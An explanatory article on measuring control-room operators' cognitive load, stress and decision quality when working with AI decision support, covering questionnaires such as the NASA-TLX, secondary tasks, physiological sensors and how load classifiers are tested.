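# Measuring Operator Cognitive Load and Decision Quality Under Stress in AI-Assisted Control Systems

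## What is being measured when an operator works with AI support?

Control room operators monitor and steer systems that nobody could run by hand, such as power grids, process plants, railway networks and sectors of airspace. Software has long done part of this work, such as holding a temperature steady or disconnecting a faulty line. AI support, which is newer, diagnoses, predicts, ranks options or recommends actions, but leaves the decision to the operator. Researchers studying this arrangement measure how much of an operator's limited mental capacity the work takes up (cognitive load, or mental workload), how good the operator's decisions are, and how both change under stress. Many of their methods come from military and civil aviation and have since spread to other industries.

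A hypothetical power grid incident illustrates what can be measured. A storm knocks out a high-voltage line in the early evening. Within a minute, the operator has 38 alarms on the screen, and a parallel line is carrying 112% of the current it can carry continuously. If nothing changes, that line will overheat and disconnect automatically after 20 minutes. An AI assistant recommends a switching operation at a nearby substation that would divert some of the current.

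Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures* (2025), describe an assistant of this kind as a use case from the power industry. They call the operator's time limit the Last Time To Decide, which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. With a deadline at minute 20, an operator must decide by minute 14 if the switching takes 6 minutes. The alternative, shifting production between power stations, takes 12 minutes, so the operator must choose it by minute 8. An operator who spends the first ten minutes checking the AI's advice can no longer shift production in time.

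### Supervisory control and its ironies

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control. Thomas Sheridan's strict definition, given in the encyclopedia article *Supervisory control*, limits the term to people who intermittently program a computer and continually receive information from it while the computer itself closes the control loop. In remarks on the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) website, he divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring the automation, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience. AI support helps with diagnosing problems and choosing interventions, which operators used to do on their own.

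AI-based decision support is recent in grid control, where engineers have mostly searched for remedies by hand and tested them in simulations. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa et al., 2025) identifies GridOptions as the first such tool in the control room of a transmission system operator, the company that runs a high-voltage grid. GridOptions presents evidence for and against several options, whereas a simpler assistant would offer one recommendation to accept or reject.

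This kind of help can make the operator's remaining work harder. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the operator the rest, along with the duty to watch the automation and take over when it fails. But skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has only monitored for years may now be inexperienced. Knowledge of the current state of the process also takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator who must take over from a computer within seconds doesn't have that time.

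Monitoring is no easier. Bainbridge drew on vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching for more than about half an hour when very little happens. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than people do, an operator cannot verify its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

Checking advice also takes effort. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which the system performed worse with computer aid, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the advice added to their work. But she also cites work by Ephrath and Young in which people controlled a single loop better by hand but did better with an autopilot in the busier setting of a cockpit simulator. This suggests that aid helps mainly when load is high, so a designer who wants to act on this has to know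 how high the load is.

Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, extended the argument to AI. Her central concern is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who monitor automation lose track of the situation because of poor displays, lapses of attention and loss of engagement, and then struggle to intervene. She links it to major accidents in power grid operations, oil drilling and aviation. Under her "automation conundrum", the more automation a system has, and the more reliable that automation is, the less likely its operators are to notice critical information and take over when they must. Her remarks on how little AI could do have dated quickly, but the conundrum does not depend on them, since it predicts that operators will find it harder to step in as the automation improves.

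Two of her other points matter for measurement. People tend to anchor on an AI recommendation and then look for information with that answer in mind, so the operator's judgment is not independent of the AI's. People are also poor judges of how well they understand what is happening. A meta-analysis of 37 studies found a very weak correlation between how aware people thought they were and how aware they were on objective tests.

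### From alarms to outcome

The 38 alarms, the telephone calls and the ticking deadline are task load: demands that the situation places on whoever is on shift. Cognitive load is what those demands take out of a particular person. O'Donnell and Eggemeier, in *Workload Assessment Methodology* (1986), define it as the portion of the operator's limited capacity that a task actually requires. As a fraction,

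L = D / C,

where D is the capacity the task demands from this operator and C is the capacity the operator has available. No instrument reads off D or C, which is why the field relies on indirect measures, but the fraction explains why the same alarms weigh differently on different people. A veteran who recognises all 38 as one fault might need 40 units out of 100, a load of 0.4. A novice who reads them one by one might need 90 units and, late in a night shift, have only 80 to give. The load is then about 1.1, and some part of the task will go undone.

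Theorists disagree about whether C is one pool or several. *Workload, Situation Awareness, and Teamwork* (2015), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guide for its reviewers, covers both views. If there are several pools, a telephone call interferes more with reading alarm texts than with following a line on the grid diagram, because the call and the texts both use language.

Acute stress differs from load. In the account of stress that the NRC guide treats as the most widely accepted, people weigh a threat against their resources for coping with it. An expert can work close to full capacity without feeling threatened, while an operator with almost nothing to do may be frightened by a single alarm that makes no sense. Stress and load still tend to rise together, and stress can change how people make decisions.

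Situation awareness is the operator's grasp of events, and Endsley's standard model divides it into three levels. In the storm, the operator perceives that the parallel line is at 112%, comprehends that the lost line, not a surge in demand, caused this, and projects that the overload will spread if the parallel line disconnects too.

The last distinction is between a decision and its outcome. Decision quality depends on what the operator could have known at the time, while the system outcome also depends on equipment, weather and luck. *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* (Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues, 2025) points out that an air traffic control exercise without a collision is not necessarily a success. A controller should never issue a clearance that would put two aircraft on a collision course if the radio failed, even though the radio nearly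 always works.

Task load produces cognitive load and sometimes stress, both of which affect situation awareness. Situation awareness shapes the operator's decision, which, together with chance, produces the outcome. A poor action brings new alarms, which add to task load. AI support acts at several points in this chain. It can shorten the alarm list, add messages to read, direct attention, or supply the decision itself.

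Each link can fail, so that one quantity changes while the next does not. O'Donnell and Eggemeier describe the link between load and performance as a curve with three regions. At low to moderate load, people compensate by working harder, and performance stays level. Once load exceeds their capacity, performance falls as load rises. At extreme load, performance is already so poor that more load barely changes it. If a second storm alarm arrives and the operator still picks the right switching operation at minute 9, the decision log looks the same as on a calmer evening, even though the operator has less spare capacity for the next fault.

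Cognitive load, situation awareness, decision quality and outcome can also diverge in other ways. If the operator accepts the recommendation without opening the grid diagram, cognitive load drops and the decision may be just as good, but the operator loses situation awareness. Or the operator chooses well, but a circuit breaker jams and the shift ends in a disconnection. Or the operator delays past minute 14, and the overload clears by itself because the wind drops. A supervisor who looked only at outcomes would rate the operator who delayed above the one who chose well.

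Two measures that should agree often diverge, which researchers call a dissociation. *What do subjective workload scales really measure?* (Matthews, De Winter and Hancock, 2019) lists correlations between people's load ratings on the NASA-TLX questionnaire and their performance on ten demanding tasks, including vigilance tests, mental arithmetic and simulated driving. Samples ranged from 101 to 342 people. The expected negative correlation appeared in four of the tasks. The strongest was −0.35, which means that rated load accounted for about 12% of the differences in performance on that task. These correlations compare different people, and the link may be closer when the same person is followed from easy to hard conditions.

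### What makes a measure good

The NRC guide gives rules of thumb for five criteria. Several use Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The one for reliability uses Cronbach's alpha, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely a questionnaire's items agree.

| Criterion | Question | Rule of thumb in the NRC guide |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does it capture load and not something else? | Correlates at 0.5 or more with established load measures, below 0.3 with unrelated traits |
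| Reliability | Does it give consistent readings? | Alpha of at least 0.70; above 0.90 for assessing individuals |
| Sensitivity | Does it respond when load changes? | d of 0.8 or more for a large rise in task demands |
| Diagnosticity | Does it show which kind of load, or its source? | Expert judgement; no number |
| Intrusiveness | Does measuring disturb the work? | Performance loss of no more than d = 0.2 |

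If control room operators take 300 seconds on average to resolve an overload, with a standard deviation of 60, a rating prompt on the screen should slow them by no more than 12 seconds, or 0.2 standard deviations. If load scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a large increase in alarms should raise them by at least 12 points, or 0.8 standard deviations.

Hardly any technique does well on every criterion. Questionnaires are sensitive to load and cause little disruption when people fill them in afterwards, but they seldom show where the load comes from. A second task alongside the main one can locate the strain, for instance in perception or in movement, but it interferes with the main task. Performance on the main task takes no extra effort to observe, but it shows little about load until the operator is already overloaded.

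Validity in one setting also does not guarantee validity in another. Researchers validated the NASA-TLX in aviation, and the NRC guide treats its use in a nuclear control room as a new circumstance that needs its own test. The guide's requirement that load measures correlate strongly with one another is hard to meet. Matthews and colleagues cite a study in which questionnaire ratings and five physiological sensors were largely independent. They see two options: keep any measure that predicts errors, whatever it reflects, or abandon the idea of a single workload and work out which separate states the various instruments detect. The first option is enough for a company that wants early warning of errors, but not for a designer who needs to know why a display tires people.

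### From measure to performance indicator

O'Donnell and Eggemeier observed that asking whether workload is too high is meaningless until someone states the criterion for "too high". A key performance indicator (KPI) supplies that criterion. It is a quantity that an organisation uses to judge a system, defined with a unit, a data source, a baseline and a target. A load score of 62 is a measurement, and it becomes part of a KPI once the organisation has fixed which operators and scenarios it covers, what the score was before the AI was introduced, and what level would trigger a change.

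For the storm scene, one KPI could be the percentage of overload alarms where the operator commits to an acceptable action before the Last Time To Decide. The data would come from simulator logs and a panel of experts who judge the actions. If the same crews reach 80% without the AI, the company might set a target of 90% with it.

*Guidance for Measured Indicators of Human Performance* (2021), by EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, uses the safety specialist John Wreathall's requirements for such indicators. They should be quantitative, use existing data, rest on sources that nobody can manipulate, and be simple and worthwhile enough to serve as goals, because people start to pursue an indicator for its own sake once it exists. Operators could pursue the storm KPI in this way, reaching 90% by accepting every recommendation within seconds, if the AI is right often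 enough. A second indicator, based on scenarios in which the AI is wrong, would reveal this habit.

### Why the AI's accuracy is not enough

Suppose the assistant recommends the right action in a share *a* of cases. The operator follows correct advice in a share *f* of those cases, and finds the right action in a share *r* of the cases where the advice is wrong. The two together are then right in

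P = a·f + (1 − a)·r

of all cases. Take an AI that is right 95% of the time and an operator who corrects 60% of its errors. If the operator follows 90% of the good advice, P is 0.885, worse than the AI alone. At 99% it is 0.97, which is better. To break even, this operator can afford to reject only about 3% of correct recommendations. An AI with an accuracy of just 80% would do better than the first pair if its operator followed 95% of the good advice and corrected 80% of the errors: P would be 0.92.

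Experiments show this loss. A meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024; abstract on The Living Library) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, humans and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). According to a follow-up paper, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), combinations gained where humans were better than the AI and lost where the AI was better, as one would expect from the break-even sum.

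AI support can fail to improve decisions even when people take its advice into account. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of radiologists in which a highly capable tool brought no measurable improvement. The radiologists shifted their assessments towards the tool's predictions, but by too little. They also overlooked that they and the AI were often looking at the same information, so they counted it twice.

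The pooled experiments covered tasks such as classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code, so their average cannot be applied to an operator with 38 alarms and 14 minutes. The formula also leaves out time and effort, so a correct decision at minute 15 counts as a success in P even though it comes too late for the line. In nuclear power, NRC's *Integrated System Validation* sets a wider test, requiring trials to support a defensible inference about how the integrated system will perform under actual operating conditions.

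## How can cognitive load be measured by asking operators or adding a second task?

The simplest way to measure how much of an operator's capacity a task uses is to ask the operator, during or after the task. Another way is to add a small second task and measure how much of it the operator completes. Neither method needs the sensors used to track heart rate or eye movements, but researchers have argued for decades about how to interpret the results.

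### The NASA-TLX, step by step

Most researchers who measure cognitive load by asking operators use the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, by Hart and Staveland, describes the 16 experiments behind it, which ranged from simple laboratory tasks to aircraft simulation. The questionnaire has six scales. Mental demand, physical demand and temporal demand (time pressure) cover what the task required of the person, while performance, effort and frustration cover how the person dealt with it.

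NASA's manual for the computer version describes a two-part procedure. In the first part, the operator rates each scale by marking a line with 20 equal intervals, and the software converts the mark to a number from 0 to 100. Five of the lines run from low to high, and the performance line runs from good to poor, so a higher number always means more load.

The second part sets the weights. The six scales make 15 pairs, and for each pair the operator picks the scale that contributed more to the task's load. A scale's weight is the number of times the operator picks it, from 0 to 5, and the weights add up to 15. The overall score is the sum of each rating times its weight, divided by 15. Many researchers skip the pairs and take the plain average of the six ratings, which is called the "raw" TLX.

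Suppose the operator from the storm scene fills in the questionnaire after a simulator run without AI support:

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Physical demand | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Performance | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Effort | 65 | 3 | 195 |
| Frustration | 50 | 2 | 100 |
| Sum | 325 | 15 | 1,015 |

The weighted score is 1,015 / 15 = 67.7, and the raw score is 325 / 6 = 54.2. The same answers give results 13.5 points apart because the weights drop physical demand and give time pressure a third of the total weight. A reader who sees only "TLX = 54" cannot tell which demands the operator faced that evening.

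Readers often can't tell whether a published NASA-TLX score is raw or weighted. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, examined 75 papers from CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction. Fourteen reported using the raw version and two the weighted one. Most of the rest didn't give enough detail to tell.

Researchers disagree about whether the weights are worth the trouble. *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (Hart, 2006) found 29 studies that compared the raw and weighted scores, and the raw score was variously more, less or equally sensitive. Babaei and colleagues call the weighting obsolete. They point out that an operator who answers the pairs consistently must end up with the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the top scale always gets a third of the total weight and the bottom one gets nothing, whatever that person's real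 priorities. NASA still describes the overall score as a weighted average.

Data from working control rooms suggest that choosing between weighted and raw scores matters less than using the same method throughout. Fallahi, Motamedzade and colleagues (2016), in *Assessment of operators' mental workload using physiological and subjective measures*, gave the weighted version to 40 operators in cement, city traffic and power plant control centres, after five minutes of low load and again after five minutes of high load. The average weighted score rose 11.3 points, from 52.1 to 63.4. Averaging the six published scale means gives raw scores of 46.9 and 57.1, a rise of 10.2. But a company that weighted the low-load scores and not the high-load scores would see a rise of only 5 points.

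NASA acknowledges in its instructions that the direction of the performance scale has confused some people. Fallahi and colleagues interpret a higher score as good performance, the reverse of NASA's form. If an operator means to mark 10, for very good performance, but marks 90 by mistake, the raw score rises by 13 points. *Tipping the Scales*, Taylor's thesis on the design of the questionnaire, lists inconsistent layouts and rounding among the questionnaire's other known problems.

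### Ratings during the work

A questionnaire at the end of a run gives one number, even if the run had both idle and frantic minutes. Babaei and colleagues cite a framework by Xie and Salvendy that separates peak load, average load and accumulated load, which is the average multiplied by the duration. An end-of-run rating mixes all three in unknown proportions.

Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA) instead records how load changes over time. Jordan and Brennen, in *Instantaneous Self Assessment (ISA)*, describe a set-up for air traffic control in which each working position has a keyboard with five keys. When a light comes on, the controller presses the key that matches their current workload, from under-used at the lowest key to overloaded at the highest.

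With a prompt every two minutes, the storm operator would give seven ratings by the deadline at minute 14. Without the AI, the ratings might be 2, 3, 5, 5, 3, 2 and 1. With it, they might all be 3. Both runs would average 3, but the operator without the AI would be overloaded at minutes 6 and 8, just before the option to shift production expired.

Beyond this timeline, ISA provides little information. Its five-point scale is coarse, and a rating of 5 doesn't show whether the telephone, the alarms or the AI's messages caused the load. The ratings do seem to track load. Tattersall and Foord, in *An experimental evaluation of instantaneous self-assessment as a measure of workload* (1996), found that ISA ratings correlated with ratings given after the task, with heart rate variability and with errors on a tracking task.

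The prompts can also disrupt the work. A method note titled *Subjective Workload Assessment Technique (SWAT)* reports a comparison of ISA with SWAT, which asks for three answers at a time, each on three levels. SWAT disturbed the controllers' work more, whether they answered by voice or by keyboard, but the note also raises doubts about ISA, particularly under heavy stress. For trials on live traffic, *Instantaneous Self Assessment (ISA)* recommends the method only if a person triggers the prompts and is responsible for not distracting the controller. This precaution is sensible, but it biases the record because a considerate colleague will hold back prompts when load is highest. Researchers should therefore report skipped and unanswered prompts along with the ratings.

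The Bedford scale, which Roscoe and Ellis developed for pilots, uses yes-or-no questions to lead the operator to one of ten ratings. If the task could not be completed, the rating is 10. If it could be completed but the load was not tolerable, the rating is 7 to 9. A tolerable load is rated 4 to 6 if it was not satisfactory without a reduction, and 1 to 3 if it was. Within each band, the operator picks a rating largely by how much capacity was left for additional tasks. Unlike the NASA-TLX, the scale has a built-in boundary between tolerable and intolerable load. Working through the questions takes longer than pressing a key, so the scale fits a pause between events better than the middle of one. The single rating also doesn't show what caused the load, and the operator has to guess at capacity that was never used.

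### Making the operator spend the spare capacity

A secondary task tests an operator's spare capacity instead of relying on a guess. If the storm takes up 80% of the operator's capacity, 20% remains for the second task, and performance on that task should fall as the storm gets worse. Matthews and colleagues note that reaction times on a second task may slow even while the operator keeps the main task steady. Decision logs don't reveal the added load in that case. Reaction times also have a true zero, so a 600-millisecond response took twice as long as a 300-millisecond one, whereas a TLX score of 60 can't be read as twice the load of a score of 30.

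The detection response task is a standardised second task from driving research. A small light or a vibrating pad on the skin gives a signal every three to five seconds, and the person answers by pressing a button strapped to a finger. Software logs the reaction time and counts a miss if no press comes within 2.5 seconds.

Suppose the storm operator, with no other task, responds to signals in 350 milliseconds on average and misses 1% of them. During the storm, these figures rise to 610 milliseconds and 16% without AI support, but only to 520 milliseconds and 8% with it, so the AI seems to have freed some capacity. Now suppose that in a harder storm the operator averages 480 milliseconds but misses 40% of the signals. The average is faster only because it covers just the signals the operator answered, presumably in calmer moments. Reaction time therefore has to be interpreted together with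 the miss rate.

Responses to the second task also depend on which task the operator puts first. An operator who attends to the light at the expense of the grid will seem to have a low load, so the instructions must give the grid priority and the researcher must check that performance on it held up. The type of signal also matters if mental capacity comes in several pools, because a light competes with reading alarm texts more than a vibration does. A quick response shows that the operator had spare capacity, but not why. The AI may have taken over some of the work, or the operator may have stopped checking the AI.

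The detection task is poorly suited to real operations. At one signal every four seconds, the 14 minutes before the storm deadline would contain 210 signals. Each would take a little attention away from a live grid, and operators could mistake a flashing light for an alarm. An operator who does the job properly will ignore the signals when the situation becomes serious, so the misses will then reflect priorities more than capacity. Researchers can instead use an existing duty as the second task, such as answering routine calls, and measure the delay. This adds no work, but three calls in a quarter of an hour give only a very rough estimate. The detection task belongs in the simulator, and even there researchers need a run without it to check that it stays within the NRC guide's limit on intrusiveness.

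### The dispute over the NASA-TLX

De Waard and Lewis-Evans (2014), in *Self-report scales alone cannot capture mental workload*, question the reliability of retrospective ratings and add that a single rating cannot reflect load that varied during the task. Results in NASA's manual partly address this criticism. In a helicopter simulation and a supervisory control simulation, ratings that people gave while watching a replay correlated highly with those they had given at the time. Because the replay helped people remember the task, this result supports pausing a recording after each phase to ask for ratings, but it gives less support to a form that an operator fills in at the end of a shift.

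Another criticism is that people use the scales by different standards. One operator may give a rating of 70 to the same load that another rates 45, and de Waard and Lewis-Evans add that in some cultures it may be harder to admit that a task took effort. They argue that because the ratings have no absolute reference point, a study that relies on them alone can only compare conditions that the same people have experienced.

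Babaei and colleagues had 98 people type sentences with a single key while groups of letters lit up in turn, each for one second in the easy version and half a second in the hard one. People in the hard version needed more than twice as many steps per letter (11.81 against 5.64). Yet their average raw TLX score was 48, slightly below the easy group's 52, and the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers take this as evidence that the questionnaire lacks sensitivity, but they also note that the result may have occurred because each person saw only one version and had nothing to compare it with.

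In the control room study by Fallahi and colleagues, the same operators rated both conditions, and their scores did differ between the two. But this isn't a clean test either, because the researchers had chosen the low-load and high-load blocks from interviews with the operators and their supervisors. The ratings therefore partly confirm what the operators had already said.

Nobody has established a score at which overload begins. Hart wrote that researchers were still a long way from a "redline" that would hold across tasks. In reviews cited by Babaei and colleagues, the average score across 556 papers was 42, and another collection of 1,173 scores ranged from about 6 to 88. People who only waited still scored 12 and 14.8. A score of 62 is therefore above average, but these figures don't establish whether it is dangerous. De Waard and Lewis-Evans suggest using performance to set the critical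 level, where one can be defined. For the storm operator, it could be the load score above which decisions start to miss the Last Time To Decide, established for that task and group of operators.

The deepest disagreement is over whether the total score means anything. *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index* (Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey, 2023) argues that it does not. Babaei and colleagues cite evidence that ratings follow load along an S-shaped curve, so a step from 40 to 50 need not equal one from 80 to 90, and a score of 80 does not mean a third more load than 60. Adding six such ratings together compounds the problem. The total can also hide how the individual ratings relate to performance. Matthews and colleagues list results from a vigilance test with 342 people. Those who rated their own performance as poor tended to do worse (a correlation of −0.42), and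 those who reported more effort tended to do better (0.23), but the overall score had almost no correlation with performance (−0.01).

Hart sees the separate scales as one of the questionnaire's strengths because they can help a designer find the source of a problem. Babaei and colleagues are less optimistic, and ask what the designer should change if frustration turns out to be the main source of load. Afzal, Prouzeau and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms*, avoided this problem by using the Workload Profile with Australian energy market operators. Operators report how much attention they gave to each of eight kinds of processing, including listening, speaking and spatial work. These are closer to what a designer can change in a control room.

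Joost de Winter offers a more modest defence in a 2014 article. He treats workload as an operational concept, so the score is whatever the procedure yields, and it is justified if it predicts something useful. In their reply, de Waard and Lewis-Evans accept this and compare workload to IQ, which is what IQ tests measure. They object only to using the NASA-TLX as the only measure of workload. De Winter also doubts that the NASA-TLX is dominant because of its quality, and suspects that researchers use it because others did before them. On the operational view, the complaint about the total score is much weaker, but anyone who uses the score has to show that it predicts something in the control room being studied.

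### The same operator with and without the AI

Most of these objections weaken when each operator works through comparable scenarios with and without AI support. Differences in personal standards largely cancel out. If one operator's raw score falls from 70 to 58 with the AI and another's falls from 45 to 33, both drop by 12 points. If the first had worked only with the AI and the second only without it, the AI would seem to have raised the load by 13 points.

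The choice of weights can change how much an AI appears to reduce workload. Suppose that with the AI the storm operator's ratings change from 70, 20, 80, 40, 65 and 50 to 75, 20, 50, 35, 60 and 45. Time pressure has eased, but checking the advice has added some mental demand. With the original weights, the score falls from 67.7 to 57.0, a drop of 10.7 points. If the operator repeats the 15 comparisons and now ranks mental demand first, with weights of 5, 0, 3, 1, 4 and 2, the drop is 8.3. The raw score falls by 6.7. NASA's manual allows one set of weights for several versions of a task if the sources of load are fairly similar, but AI support may well change those sources. The raw score uses no weights, which is a good reason to use it here and to choose it before the trial.

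The order of the runs also matters. Hart warns that one task can affect the ratings of the next, and that people stretch or shrink the scale to fit the tasks in the study. Operators should therefore practise on an easy and a hard scenario first, and then half should start with the AI and half without it. Babaei and colleagues found no carry-over when they put an easy or a hard memory task before a typing task (average scores of 49.9 and 50.6), but their questionnaire had also failed to detect the difficulty of the typing, so it might not have been able to detect carry-over. The questionnaire should be given in the same format throughout, either on paper or on screen. Babaei and colleagues cite an experiment in which people gave higher ratings on a computer, while *Investigating the Task Load* (2025) describes the same experiment as finding the two formats comparable.

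A change in a single operator's score is still weak evidence. Babaei and colleagues report an alpha of 0.74 for the raw TLX, which by the NRC guide's rule is high enough for comparing groups but well below the 0.90 needed for assessing individuals. Taking alpha as the reliability and their standard deviation of about 13.4 points, the random error in one score is 13.4 × √(1 − 0.74), or 6.8 points. For the difference between two scores, it is 9.7 points. One operator's score would have to change by about 19 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, far more than it did in the storm example. For the average change across 12 operators, the threshold is between 5 and 6 points, without accounting for the AI helping some operators more than others.

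Because the steps on the scale may be unequal, the direction of change is safer evidence than its size. Suppose 10 of 12 operators report lower load with the AI. If the AI made no difference, a split at least that lopsided in either direction would occur about 4% of the time. Such a trial can support the claim that the AI reduced reported load for most of these operators in this scenario, but not that it reduced load by 12%.

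Even a sound comparison does not show what caused the difference. In *Precision Proactivity*, Lepine, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied 34 finance professionals working with a chatbot. They decided against the NASA-TLX because it cannot track load from moment to moment or separate what the user adds from what the AI adds, and repeated questionnaires would have disrupted the work. In a control room, operators also know when the AI is on, and those who like it may rate the work as easier just because they like it. Repeating some of the runs with a detection task helps to test this, because enthusiasm is more likely to lower a rating than to shorten a reaction time. If ratings fall but reaction times and misses do not change, the lower ratings may only reflect that operators like the AI.

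## How can load be estimated from the body, the eyes and system logs?

Questionnaires either interrupt operators or come too late, and a detection task adds signals that are unacceptable in a live control room. But an operator's heart, skin, eyes and brain respond to the work, and the control system already logs alarms and commands. Researchers train software to turn these data into an estimate of load that updates every few seconds. However, each signal also responds to things other than load, and people differ in how their bodies respond.

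### What each signal responds to

Effort and threat both activate the sympathetic nervous system, which speeds up the heart, makes the skin sweat and widens the pupils. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. *Block-Wise Domain Adaptation for Workload Prediction from fNIRS Data* explains that functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines light through the skull and measures how much returns. Blood absorbs this light differently depending on how much oxygen it carries, so the reading reflects activity in the outer layer of the brain.

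| Signal | Usual change as load rises | Main confounders |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate and its variability | Rate rises, variability falls | Movement and speech |
| Skin conductance | Rises | Heat and movement |
| Pupil size | Widens | Light |
| Gaze | Spreads under time pressure, clusters under mental demand | Screen layout and skill |
| EEG | Theta waves strengthen, alpha waves weaken | Blinks and muscle activity |
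| fNIRS | Oxygen level rises at the front of the brain | Movement and blood flow in the scalp |

Heart rate variability is the variation in the time between beats. One common index, RMSSD, is the square root of the average squared difference between successive intervals. If four intervals last 800, 820, 790 and 810 milliseconds, the differences are 20, −30 and 20, and RMSSD is about 24 milliseconds. Speaking changes breathing, which changes heart rhythm, so even an easy telephone call can shift the reading.

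Some heart indices also need more recording time than an emergency may allow. In *Consumer-Grade Wearable Sensors for Classifying Pilot Workload and Stress*, Xu, Cao and colleagues (2026) recorded 35 pilots on training flights, in segments of roughly one to three minutes. An index that compares slow and fast heart rhythms had almost no reliability (0.007) across these segments. Guidelines recommend five minutes of data for this index, and the storm operator has only 14 minutes to decide. Afzal and colleagues chose RMSSD for their control room study partly because researchers have used it on recordings as short as 10 seconds.

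Skin conductance was easier to record in flight, but Xu and colleagues caution that it can rise with physical effort, heat, novelty or a remark from the instructor. Light similarly confounds pupil size. It can change the diameter by several millimetres, whereas mental effort typically widens the pupils by less than one. If an operator looks from a dark grid diagram to a white procedure document, the pupils will narrow even if the procedure is hard to follow.

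Gaze depends less on lighting. In *Sensitivity of the Spatial Distribution of Fixations*, Maggi and Di Nocera (2021) had 30 students play Tetris while an eye tracker recorded their fixations, the points where the gaze rests. The index is the average distance from each fixation to its nearest neighbour, divided by the distance expected for random points, which is 0.5 × √(A/N) for N fixations over an area A. For 50 fixations over a million square pixels, the expected distance is 71 pixels. An actual average of 50 pixels gives an index of 0.71, meaning the fixations cluster, while an average of 85 gives 1.20, meaning they spread out.

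The players' fixations spread out when the blocks fell faster, and clustered when the blocks rose from the bottom of the screen, which made the game mentally harder. The index can therefore help distinguish time pressure from mental difficulty, but a storm brings both, and their effects could cancel out. Fixations also vary with skill. Afzal and colleagues cite a study of process plant control in which people who handled a disturbance successfully had more concentrated fixations while responding.

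In EEG recordings, theta waves (4–8 cycles a second) at the front of the head tend to strengthen under load, while alpha waves (8–13 cycles a second) further back tend to weaken. Blinks contaminate the theta range, and speech and movement add electrical activity from muscles. EEG is therefore difficult to use on an operator who talks while looking around several screens.

### From raw signal to load estimate

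In a flight study, Xu and colleagues estimated pilots' workload and stress from body sensors. Each pilot wore a chest strap that recorded heart activity and a wristband that recorded skin conductance and temperature. The pilots rated their workload and stress from 0 to 10 after take-off, a steep turn, a stall and the landing. The researchers trained software to predict from the sensor data whether a rating was high or low, so its estimates share the weaknesses of the ratings. They put the reliability of a single rating at about 0.75, which limits how closely any sensor can match it.

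The next step is to remove artefacts, which are readings that don't come from the bodily process being measured. About 9% of the heart data were unusable, and take-off was the worst segment. In *One size does not fit all*, Vogl, O'Brien and St. Onge (2025) used simple rules for pupil data, dropping readings below 1 millimetre and readings in which the pupil's size changed implausibly fast. But busy operators move and talk more, so cleaning may remove data from the moments that matter most.

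Researchers then correct for each person's baseline, because one operator's resting heart rate may be another's rate under strain. Xu and colleagues converted each value x to

z = (x − median) / (1.4826 × MAD),

where the median is the person's own and MAD is the median distance of that person's values from it. If an operator has a median heart rate of 68 and a MAD of 4, then 80 beats a minute gives a z of 2.0. For a colleague with a median of 78 and the same MAD, 80 beats gives only 0.3. The formula uses values from the whole session, so it suits a debriefing afterwards. A live system needs a baseline from earlier recordings.

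The software also divides the recording into time windows and summarises each one with numbers called features, such as average heart rate or skin conductance peaks per minute. In the flight study, a 30-second window started every 10 seconds, and the three sensors together produced 102 features.

To train a classifier, researchers must also decide what counts as high load. Xu and colleagues took each rating, subtracted the pilot's own average across the flight and the other pilots' average for that segment, then added back the other pilots' overall average. Suppose a pilot rates the stress of the stall at 7 and averages 5 across the flight, while the other pilots average 5.3 for the stall and 4.6 overall. The result is 7 − 5 − 5.3 + 4.6 = 1.3, which is above zero, so the stall counts as "high" for that pilot. This method removes differences in personal standards and makes it harder for the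 classifier to succeed just by recognising the manoeuvre. The classifier then searches for combinations of features that separate high from low.

### Why testing on known people inflates accuracy

The last step is testing, where the method can matter more than the sensor. Many researchers split the windows at random into a training set and a test set. Each person's windows then end up in both, and the classifier can do well by learning that person's traits, such as a high resting heart rate. If windows overlap, a test window can also be nearly a copy of a training window, since two 30-second windows that start 10 seconds apart share 20 seconds of data. Leave-one-subject-out testing avoids both problems by training on everyone except one person, testing on that person, and repeating this for each person.

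Xu and colleagues tried both methods on the same flights. They report macro F1, a score that counts both misses and false alarms and weights high and low load equally. Guessing would score about 0.5. Booth, Mehmood and Zeinali (2026) made a similar comparison in *Benchmarking Multimodal Workload Classification*, using EEG, heart and pupil data from people doing mental arithmetic. They report balanced accuracy, the share of correct classifications averaged across load levels. Their scores are lower partly because the classifiers had to distinguish three to eight load levels.

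| Test | Known people | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, stress (macro F1) | 0.853 | 0.607 |
| Xu and colleagues, workload (macro F1) | 0.791 | 0.598 |
| Booth and colleagues, one 6-second window per problem (balanced accuracy) | 0.382 | 0.269 |
| Booth and colleagues, overlapping 3-second windows (balanced accuracy) | 0.466 | 0.264 |

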